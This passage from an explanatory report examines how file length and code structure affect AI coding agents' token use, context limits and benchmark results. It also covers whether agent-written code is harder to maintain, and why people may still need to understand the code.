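The main analysis adjusted for how many lines a pull request changed, but not for the length of the changed files. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also adjusted for file length, the link between CodeHealth and tokens became too small to distinguish from zero for all three models, and for Sonnet 5 it was slightly reversed.

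This happened because long files nearly always had low health scores and short files high ones, with a correlation of about −0.7. To control for length, an analysis has to compare healthy and unhealthy files of equal length, and the sample contained few such files. Length itself was still linked to token use. Each doubling in the number of lines went with about 13% more tokens for Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek and 6% more for Qwen.

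Longer files take more work to read. The agents started with only the changed lines and opened files through a tool that returned at most 500 lines at a time. Reading a typical unhealthy file in full would take five calls, compared with one for a typical healthy file. An agent doesn't always need the whole file, but finding the relevant part of a long one can take several attempts, each of which adds text to the context window.

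The researchers think that bad structure increases token use largely by making files longer. A file often grows because its functions do too much or because it contains code that belongs elsewhere, and both lower its CodeHealth score. If so, an analysis that controls for length also removes part of what the score is meant to measure, and splitting up the file would actually reduce token use.

But files can also be long because a program generated them, or because they contain tables of data or hundreds of small tests. Such files take more tokens to read even if they are well structured. The 465 pull requests can't show how much of the extra cost comes from these files and how much comes from badly structured ones.

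Messy code may contain more tokens than cleaner code with the same number of lines. Another CodeScene study, *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues, 2026), counted the tokens in nearly 25,000 contest programs, using the tokenizers of four model families. In Java and C++, programs in the lowest CodeHealth group had about 44% more tokens than those in the highest, and lower-scoring programs still tended to have more when the number of lines was the same. In Python, the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for length. The study measured only the size of the text, not how many tokens an agent would use while working on it.

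The researchers also had Qwen3-Coder-30B write tests for the programs, then planted small faults in the code to see how many the tests would catch. The tests caught a median of 35% of the faults in the Java programs with the lowest scores and 95% in those with the highest. The results varied so much that the overall correlation was only 0.21, and the results exclude programs whose tests didn't run properly before the faults were planted. Still, the experiment suggests that, for a mid-sized model, unhealthy code can lead to worse work as well as higher costs.

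Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs help to separate the effect of structure from that of length, because the two versions of each codebase differ in size by no more than about 20%. Cleaner code reduced input tokens by 7% in these pairs, compared with 22% to 35% in the review study. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different, but it suggests that shorter files account for much of the saving in reviews.

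The BCEL task shows that good structure can save tokens even when the files stay just as long. A cleanup that only improves a score, for example by removing minor rule violations from a 2,000-line file, probably won't save many tokens. Splitting the file into parts whose names show what they do is more likely to save them, because the agent can find the part it needs without reading the rest.

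## How much of a large codebase can a model take into account?

In a large codebase, an agent has to find the part it needs, because most of the code will never enter its context window.

### Does the code fit?

A codebase of 130,000 lines, near the top of the range that Trivedi and Schmitt tested, comes to 1.3 million tokens if lines average 10 tokens each, counting blank and very short lines. The true average depends on the language and the tokenizer.

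Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a context window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The codebase is about 30% larger than that. At 7 tokens per line it would fit with 90,000 tokens to spare, but the code has to share the window with everything else the agent reads and writes. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the service rejects a request whose input is too long, and a model that reaches the limit while writing stops.

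| Codebase | Tokens at 10 per line | Context windows needed | Cost of reading it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 lines | 1.3 million | 1.3 | $10.40 |
| 10 million lines | 100 million | 100 | $800 |

The last column uses the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million input tokens. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step. Text that the service has stored from an earlier step costs only 20 cents per million tokens, but it takes up just as much of the context window.

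Terser code would make little difference at this scale. If removing the formatting saved as much as Pan and colleagues measured on average, the smaller codebase would shrink to about 980,000 tokens, just under the limit. The larger one would still need about 75 context windows.

### How agents look for what they need

Suppose the shop's software has grown to ten million lines, and an agent has to cut the express surcharge to one and a half times the normal price. Until now, every delivery charge has been a whole number of euros. A heavy express parcel will now cost 13.50. Far away in the codebase, a program that sends figures to the accountants contains this function:

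```python
def export_row(order):
    return [order.number, int(order.extras)]
```

The `extras` field holds the delivery charge, and `int` drops everything after the decimal point, so the accounts will show 13 euros. The tests for `delivery_charge` will still pass.

Text search is the simplest way for an agent to look for affected code. It takes little computation, needs no preparation and always covers the current version. A search for `delivery_charge` finds every place that calls the function by name, but it doesn't find `export_row`, which contains neither "delivery" nor "express". If the programmer had called the field `delivery_total`, a search for "delivery" would have found it. Predictable names let an agent guess what to search for before it has seen the code. Some names are too common to be useful in a search. Searching for `f` matches almost every line, and even a whole-word search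 finds every unrelated variable named `f`. Text search also misses names that a program builds while running, for example by joining "delivery" to "_charge".

An index is a catalogue of the code, which software prepares in advance. One kind records where the code defines and uses each name. It could list every use of `extras`, but only if the agent knew to look up that field, and the charge may have passed through a database on the way. Another kind converts each piece of code into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the pieces closest to a question. It might find a function called `shipping_fee` for a question about delivery, but it would probably rank `export_row` low because that function looks like accounting code. This kind of index also depends on names, as the Face/Off experiments showed when the scores of OpenAI's Text-embedding-3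 fell. Either kind can go out of date when the code changes.

An agent that read the accounting program earlier may have lost an important detail, the `int`, when a summary replaced the conversation. "Exports order data for the accountants" would be a fair summary of the file, but it leaves that detail out.

Some agents keep notes in files and read them at the start of the next session. A note that all delivery charges are whole euros would help here by prompting the agent to look for code that relies on this. The change would make the note false, and unless someone corrected it, it could mislead the next agent, much as false comments misled the models in CodeCrash.

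A model can also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are copies of a model, each with its own context window. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists this among that model's abilities. Together, sub-agents can read far more than one window holds, but each reports back only what seems relevant to its own job. For example, the sub-agent reading the accounting code is unlikely to mention `int` unless the main agent has told it that charges may soon include cents.

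These methods work best together. An agent that also runs a test covering the whole path from order to accounts would probably notice the missing 50 cents. Without such a test, it would find the error only if it suspected a connection that is not stated in either piece of code.

### Does more context help?

Larger context windows reduce the need to search, but they don't prevent "context rot", the loss of accuracy that Anthropic warns of as a window fills.

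*RepoReasoner* (2026) tested how well models could predict a program's output when given either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of code retrieved from its repository. With more code, Qwen-2.5-14B improved from 36.0% to 40.3%, probably because the retrieved code was more likely to include the important part. But Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, a version trained specially on code, fell from 40.4% to 37.8%, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 also did slightly worse, evidently because the extra code distracted them.

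The pattern is also uneven at greater lengths. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models on multiple-choice questions about code, with 32,000 to 1 million tokens of context. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with length, and some models did much worse beyond a certain length. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

*CorpusQA* (2026) found a much larger drop on questions about collections of documents, not code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 with 128,000 tokens and 50.7 with 1 million, still well ahead of the other two models that could take in that much. The questions may also get harder as a collection grows, since there is more to find and combine, so context rot may not explain the whole drop.

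Current models probably handle long inputs better than these older ones, but Anthropic gives its warning on the same page that lists a window of 1 million tokens for Fable 5. So even if a codebase just about fits, it may be better to give the model only the relevant tenth, which a person or a tool still has to find.

### Changes that span many files

Few tests isolate the size of a codebase, but several now use larger changes and assess more than whether the program works. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, presented one such benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026). It measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. The graders use hidden tests and a list of criteria from the project's maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. These cover whether the change works, breaks anything else, builds cleanly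 and follows the project's conventions.

The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. It reports that the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They also made some criteria "blocking", so a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The table shows how five of the models did on both versions.

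| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score is an average that gives partial credit to solutions that pass every blocking criterion but fall short on others, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49% of the model's changes.

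Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1, but almost 28 behind on version 2.0. A strong model therefore helps a team that works on large changes more than the version 1.1 scores suggest. But size isn't the only possible cause of the drop, because version 2.0 also has stricter criteria and new kinds of task, such as security fixes.

One group of criteria tests whether the agent finds distant connections that a search can miss. A task may describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug, and the agent has to find and fix both. In the shop with three copies of `delivery_charge`, an agent that corrected only the website's copy would fail. So duplication may cause models more trouble than Seemann imagined, at least when the request mentions only one copy.

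Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from private codebases licensed from companies, because models may have seen public code in training. Each agent tried every task eight times. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%. With only ten tasks, a single one can move a score by up to 10 points, so the order of the models isn't very reliable.

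One of the tasks is to fix a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service refuses an address, the program has to report the problem but still issue the invoice, and once the customer has paid, it has to file the sale with the tax service under the invoice's number. The instructions state these rules, but the agent has to discover how the company's code stores the settings and connects to the outside services. Specific Labs required everything it tests to be stated or reasonably discoverable, so missing information shouldn't explain most of the failures.

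On Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-bench, the top models also fail more than 65% of tasks when held to a senior engineer's standard of correctness and taste. Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score 34.7%.

### A migration across 50 million lines

Agents can still do useful work on codebases hundreds of times larger than their context windows. Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to complete a migration across a 50-million-line Ruby codebase in one day. Stripe estimated that a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. At 10 tokens per line, that codebase would fill 500 context windows. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its own engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

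These are success stories from the company that sells the models, and migrations probably suit agents well. A migration usually repeats much the same change in many places, such as replacing an outdated library. With a pattern to follow, the agent can search for the old code, change one part at a time and run the tests after each change. It doesn't need to hold the whole system in its context window if the parts depend on one another in predictable ways. A single change to a business rule can be harder, even if it takes only ten lines, because nothing shows how many other places rely on the old rule.

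In Django, a framework for building websites, some database queries returned the same record more than once. A developer fixed this by adding a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates, and the tests passed. Other developers later found that the fix failed with the PostgreSQL database and removed it, and the problem stayed open for almost ten years. Reviewers eventually compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`.

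Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, gave the same problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent added `distinct()` and passed all the tests. It might have made the same mistake even with all of Django in its context window, because the objection to `distinct()` was in the developers' discussions rather than the code.

### Do agents follow a project's design rules?

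To find out how often this happens, Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract design rules from old code reviews in six open-source projects, including Django and the automation tool Ansible. A rule might specify which errors a function should catch, or that new code should reuse an existing function. They left out plain bug descriptions and simple style rules. After two annotators checked which rules were relevant to which problems, 495 problems and 1,787 rules remained.

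Agents then tried to fix the problems without seeing the rules. Three language models voted on whether each fix followed, broke or didn't involve each rule. The table shows results for four of the seven agents. In the remaining cases, none of the rules applied to the agent's fix.

| Agent and model | Average size of the original fix | Passed the tests | Followed every rule that applied | Broke at least one rule | Passed the tests and followed the rules |
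|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 13 lines | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 34.6% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 lines | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 13 lines | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 25.6% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198 lines | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 22.5% |

Whether a fix passes the tests is almost unrelated to whether it follows the rules. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the link between the two was at most 0.12 for every agent.

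The size of the change doesn't seem to explain the broken rules either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests far less often on the set of problems that needed long fixes than on the other set, but it broke rules about equally often on both. The comparison is rough because the agent programs and projects also differed. Still, it suggests that working out a large change and knowing a project's rules are separate problems, and that a larger context window would help mostly with the first.

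Agents still broke rules after being told them, so missing information was not the only cause. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their fixes, the share of fixes that broke a rule fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, the rule was to reuse the project's existing code for finding the smallest and largest values, but the revised fix used that code in some situations and contained new code for others.

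Some of these violations may be mistakes by the model judges. Human experts agreed with the judges' verdicts in about 81% of the cases they checked, and maintainers might no longer enforce a rule drawn from one old review. The agents tested are also at least a year older than current ones. FrontierCode 2.0, where maintainers wrote the criteria, is better evidence on recent models, and the best score there is still below 50%. But its scores combine design rules with other requirements, so they don't show how much newer models have improved at following the design rules.

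### What nobody wrote down

An agent with access to Django's review history could in principle have found out why `distinct()` was a bad idea. Other reasons are known only to people who never wrote them down, so a model can't find them even with a larger context window or better search.

*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how an agent can find a fix that matches the style of the surrounding code and passes the tests, but that an expert recognises as breaking a policy. The agent followed its instructions, but nobody had put the policy in the repository. If the team only talks about the mistake, another agent can make it again.

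A test may not be enough to record the policy, because two fixes can give the same result for different reasons. Suppose the shop starts to issue vouchers for free delivery, a member with a voucher places an ordinary order, and the test checks that the delivery charge is zero. One version of the code waives the charge because the customer is a member and leaves the voucher alone, while another uses up the voucher first. Both pass, but the second wastes the customer's voucher. The paper therefore proposes keeping a rejected fix as an example, together with a test that it fails and a statement of the rule it broke. Here the test would have to check that the voucher is still valid, and the statement would explain why it should be.

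*SWE-Gate* (2026) uses a similar idea to test agents. Each task has one test for the bug and another for a requirement that a reviewer might impose. It also includes one fix that repairs the bug but breaks the requirement, and one that satisfies both. These fixes show that the requirement adds something to the bug report and that an agent can meet it. A program checks the result, so models don't need to vote on it. But someone has to know the requirement before they can write a test for it.

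In an old system, that person may have left long ago. Good names and a clear structure help an agent find a rule, such as the one that members pay for express delivery, but only a comment or some other record can give the reason, which might be the courier's fee or a contract. If the reason isn't written down with the code, the agent can search any old emails and discussions that the company has kept and lets it read. If it still can't find the reason, it should probably ask someone at the shop before changing the rule.

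## Does code written by agents become harder to change?

An agent's change can pass every test and still make the code harder to change later. Trivedi and Schmitt compared paired codebases, one clean and one messy, rather than agents' code with people's, so their results can't show how often this happens. The difficulty may also depend on who makes the next change, which could be a developer, an agent starting from someone else's work, or an agent that keeps adding features to its own program.

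### Developers who inherit the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then gave each solution to a new, randomly chosen participant, who had to extend it without AI.

Newcomers who changed AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from those who changed code written without AI, either in completion time or in the CodeHealth of their work. Slower or worse work would have suggested that AI assistance had made the code harder to change. Any advantage for the AI-assisted code was also small and very uncertain. The original developers who used an assistant had a median reduction of 30.7% in completion time, although that comparison was observational.

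The experiment took place in late 2024, when most assistants completed a few lines at a time or answered questions in a chat window. A developer still decided what went into the program and had presumably read most of it. The result is therefore reassuring about code that people write with help, but it provides little evidence about changes that an agent writes from start to finish and nobody reads. The experiment also tested only one further change to each solution, so any harm that builds up slowly would not have shown.

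### Agents that build on agents' code

Repeating that experiment with code written by agents would take many developers, so Patel, Hou and colleagues had agents make the later change too (*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, 2026). Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps.

The researchers start with a real project just before its developers fixed a bug or added a feature. They delete the contents of the functions involved, leaving only the names and inputs, and have an agent rewrite the functions from a description. They keep the new version only if it passes the project's existing tests and doesn't already solve the next task. An agent running the same model then attempts the original bug fix or feature twice, once on the agent's version and once on the developers'. The task and tests are identical, so a consistent difference in success must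 come from the starting code.

The table shows how the share of solved tasks changed, in percentage points, when a model built on agent code instead of human code.

| Source of the tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
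| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code did worse in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest fall was GLM 4.7's on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Several of the other differences mean very little. The FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's fall of 12.5 points represents two tasks and Claude's rise represents one. Each difference in the Multilingual row also represents one task. Every model attempted each task only once per version, and agents often get different results on a second try.

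The overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance. In 454 cases, a model succeeded on only one of the two versions, and 64% of the time it was the human version. The average fall was about 8 points for refactoring, 6 for new features and 4 for bug fixes. These models are from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, listed at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has the same design and four models, and almost the same range of results. It appears to be an earlier version of this study, so it doesn't count as independent support.

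### Different behaviour that the tests missed

Patel and colleagues looked for features of the code that predicted which version would succeed. When the agent had altered how a function checks its input or handles errors, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high as when it hadn't. Cyclomatic complexity didn't predict which version would succeed, and neither did three other standard measures of complexity and length when applied to the first change.

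The shop's `delivery_charge` shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent rewrites the function so that it returns 0 for a negative weight instead of raising an error. The new version is just as short and readable, and it passes the existing tests if none of them uses a negative weight. Later, somebody asks for the website to show a message when a weight is invalid. The obvious way to do this is to catch the error, but the function no longer raises one for negative weights.

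One of the study's examples is a C function that should return zero when an operation fails, so that the code calling it can react. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and continued. The next change did not alter this behavior, and its test failed.

A language model labelled these differences. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with the relevant distinction in 48, and a second model gave similar results. But among the failures where the agent's first version differed meaningfully, only 20.6% traced back to that difference, and about three-quarters had another cause that the researchers didn't identify.

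The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to agents. The real project's developers wrote the tests for the second change with their own code in mind, so an agent that makes a different but sensible choice can fail them. In a company, though, the rest of the software relies on similar unwritten choices, so a different choice would cause real failures.

### Earlier failures or bad structure?

A newer benchmark, SWE-Maintain, distinguishes code that is hard to work with from code that is already broken. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Only the code carried over from one task to the next.

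The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All ten combinations solved a smaller share of the later tasks when they built on their own code, by an average of 5.6 percentage points. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because on the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the attempts that would go on to build on their own code did 1.8 points better. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

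A change can solve the new task and still leave older features broken, so in the next table a task counts as solved only if its own tests and the tests for all earlier tasks pass.

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Later tasks | Solved from developers' code | Solved from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
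| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Nearly the whole penalty is in the first row. Part of it is automatic, because an old failure that the agent doesn't repair counts against the new task. But the agents' success rate on the new task itself was also 7.6 points lower in these cases. When the inherited code passed its tests, building on it was no worse than building on the developers' code. Agents that succeeded from both starting points used about the same number of tokens from each.

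Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave for one another is mainly broken behaviour rather than code that is hard to work with. That seems right for these projects, but they are small. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' typical change was 17 lines long. An agent can read a codebase of that size several times over, so bad structure had little chance to hinder it. The evidence against any penalty is also weaker when only the new task is counted, because the data are still consistent with a loss of about four points.

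Their cases show how an agent passes on a mistake. In one, an agent had to change a library that reads lists of code changes so that it accepted text directly instead of a file. The agent split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. When its next task called for similar code elsewhere, the agent found its earlier solution and copied the mistake. The same agent got the second task right when it started from the developers' code.

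In another project, the agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which lacks a function called `xrange`. The developer defined `xrange` for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the task touched. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. But later code in the project relied on the developer's definition, and when the agent had to change how the library handles weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed because `xrange` didn't exist.

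The agents in this experiment never saw the hidden tests, so they couldn't detect that they had broken something. A team can avoid much of this breakage by keeping the tests for every earlier task and running them all after each change, as Pan and colleagues recommend. Those tests would still have missed the `xrange` case, and catching it required someone to think about the whole file rather than the failing lines.

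The results don't fully agree with CodeThread's. In CodeThread, the agent's first version also had to pass the existing tests, but agents still did worse when building on it. The CodeThread tasks come from larger and more varied projects, which may leave more behaviour untested or make structure matter more. The models also differ, and neither study can show which of these differences explains the gap.

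### Adding to the same program again and again

Three changes are few over a program's life. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems with three to eight rounds each, 196 in all. The agent writes a program from scratch in the first round and has to extend it in each later one. In one problem, it starts with a tool that searches Python files. The tool must then also handle JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, repair what it finds, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

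The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the structure. Hidden tests check the new features and all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later round fail. GPT-5.5 did best of 15 models but passed every test in only 14.8% of rounds, and no model completed a whole problem without a failure. When the researchers left out the tests from earlier rounds, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of rounds.

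They also measured the code itself in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they first give each function *f* a weight, called its mass, from its cyclomatic complexity *C* and its number of lines *L*:

mass(*f*) = *C*(*f*) × √*L*(*f*).

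Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose an agent keeps adding special cases to `delivery_charge` until it has 25 lines and a complexity of 12. Its mass is then 12 × √25 = 60. If the other functions each have a complexity of 10 or less and their combined mass is 40, erosion is 60%. If the complexity of `delivery_charge` were 10, erosion would be zero. In a small program, erosion can therefore jump when one function's complexity rises above 10.

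Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds. The function handled seven similar options with seven nearly identical pieces of code, where a short helper function would have been enough.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
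|---|---|---|
| Agents, all rounds | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 473 Python projects on GitHub | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the task | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bloated code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Fewer of the GitHub projects got worse (erosion rose in 53% of them), and those that did declined more slowly. But comparing the speed of decline step by step exaggerates the difference, because each round in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a saved change in a real project may be a few lines. The agents also had no reviewer and no reason to tidy up.

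The last two rows suggest that much of the bloat is avoidable. When its prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the average GitHub project and nearly as little verbosity. Its cost per round rose by about 11%, and the share of rounds in which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Most models' code started out better but still got worse from round to round, while GPT-5.4's code improved.

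Agents also had more trouble in later rounds. The share of rounds in which they passed the tests for the main features fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed, and the average cost per round more than doubled. The decaying code may be the cause, but later rounds may also be harder, and the program is bigger by then. Giving agents the same late task on a well-organised program would settle the question, but Orlanski and colleagues didn't do that. SWE-Maintain made that kind of comparison and found that agents did no worse on poorly structured code, though it covered far fewer changes. Newer versions of the most recent models in SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, have also come out since.

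### What happens to agents' code in real projects

The four studies in the table followed agents' pull requests on GitHub after a project had merged them, or accepted them into its code, but they measured different things. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts, in which somebody undoes a change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repair a fault in an earlier one. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed individual lines of code.

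| Study | Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Pull requests reverted within 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Share of later edits that fix a defect | about 24% | about 24% |

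Kraishan's figures are the most favourable to at least one agent, Codex. Projects reverted its changes about half as often as people's. They reverted Devin's somewhat more often than people's, and the other three agents didn't differ significantly from people. His program identified reverts by their messages and checked only the file that each pull request had changed most. It would miss a change that somebody rewrote without labelling it a revert, and it might count the revert of a different change to the same file.

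*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't significant.

However, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's changes in the same projects. Xia and Miller followed 182 projects until May 2026 and found that agents' lines were replaced about as often as people's overall. Changes that corrected a fault, though, replaced agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, and the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 112%.

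All of these studies except Xia and Miller's use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests, so they are not fully independent. Most of the pull requests date from the first half of 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are today. People also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may hand over the simple ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Rahman and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the method. They analysed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects in 88 ways, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, in nearly every analysis people either changed the agents' code later than human code or there was no clear difference.

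For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on whether the researchers treated each line as separate evidence. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner. But lines often change together. Reformatting a directory, for example, can change thousands of lines at once. When the researchers accounted for this, only three analyses still showed a difference, which is no more than chance would produce.

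The comparison also depends on which files are counted. About a third of the lines in people's pull requests, but under 4% of those in agents', were in directories for generated code or code copied from other projects. Such files tend to change all at once when someone updates them. When they were included, 50% of human lines later changed, up from 30% without them, which made agents' code look far more durable by comparison.

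It's also hard to tell which edits are bug fixes. A program that searches commit messages (the notes developers attach to saved changes) for words such as "fix" wrongly counts "fix code style" as a bug fix. Its labels agreed poorly with human labels, but those from language models agreed with them about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other. After correcting for the models' errors, Rahman and colleagues found that about one edit in four fixed a bug, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

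Xia and Miller's result depends on sorting edits in the same way, so this casts some doubt on it but doesn't refute it. Their sorting method matched a person's labels very closely on a sample of 100, and their data include almost another year of agents' work.

Two studies differ on who maintains agents' code, but they count different changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count only confirmed fixes within a month, and report that the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' pull requests. Rahman and colleagues count every later edit, including new features, and report that people made 87.7% of the edits to agents' code. An agent may well fix its own code in the first weeks and leave the rest of the maintenance to people.

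### Why fewer edits don't prove that code is better

*Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of the same lines, points out that code can stay unchanged because it works well, but also because nobody has found its faults yet. If an agent adds an incorrect delivery rule for a country where the shop has no customers, the rule may stay there for years. Developers may also build around code they don't understand, so even the worst function in a codebase can rarely change.

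Frequent edits aren't always a bad sign either. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin changed its own merged code, and in 14 of them the change continued the original task or a series of similar tasks. A team that works in small steps will produce many such edits.

How a project treats agents' work also seems to matter. In Xia and Miller's data, agents' lines changed sooner relative to people's in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The relative rate of change was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. Reviewers may catch problems early, or projects that review more may differ in other ways.

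None of these counts measures how much work the next change takes. A study by He and colleagues, cited by Xia and Miller, came closer by tracking development speed in 807 GitHub projects as they adopted the AI code editor Cursor. Development sped up only temporarily. Complexity and the number of warnings from analysis tools rose and stayed high, which slowed the projects in the long run. This fits the SlopCodeBench results, where functions kept growing, better than the SWE-Maintain results, where sound agent code carried no penalty. Both sets of results could be true if bad structure becomes a problem only after more than three small changes.

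## Why might people still need to understand the code?

In SWE-Maintain, agents did no worse when they built on their own earlier code, as long as that code worked. So people may never have to read such code to change it. But a program's owners also have to answer for it, check it, keep it running if a supplier fails them, and decide what it should do.

### Answering for failures

A programmer on call for an application gets woken up when it fails at night. *I still care about the code* asks at what point that programmer would be comfortable releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. Most teams are nervous even about letting a program update their libraries automatically.

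Suppose the shop's website starts refusing orders at 2 a.m. because a new delivery rule raises an error for island addresses. A programmer who knows where the site calculates delivery charges can switch off the rule in minutes and repair it later, but someone who has never seen the code has to find the right place first, while the shop loses orders.

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, is more concerned with accountability. Nobody can fine or imprison a model, so a person has to answer for the damage, and in Ewerlöf's view you can't be responsible for something you don't understand. In Martian Software's *AI-Written Code Is Still Your Code. Are You OK With That?* (2026), Marty Lamb argues that programmers used to understand the code they wrote because it's hard to write a working program without understanding it. Now that agents write the code, Lamb thinks companies should ask whether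 they want to own a program, including years of debugging and maintenance, before they ask whether they can build it.

One reply is that an agent can do the repair too. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who already work this way. One said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". These developers then rely on regression tests, which check that existing features still work. A team can also restore the previous version of a program, often without understanding either version.

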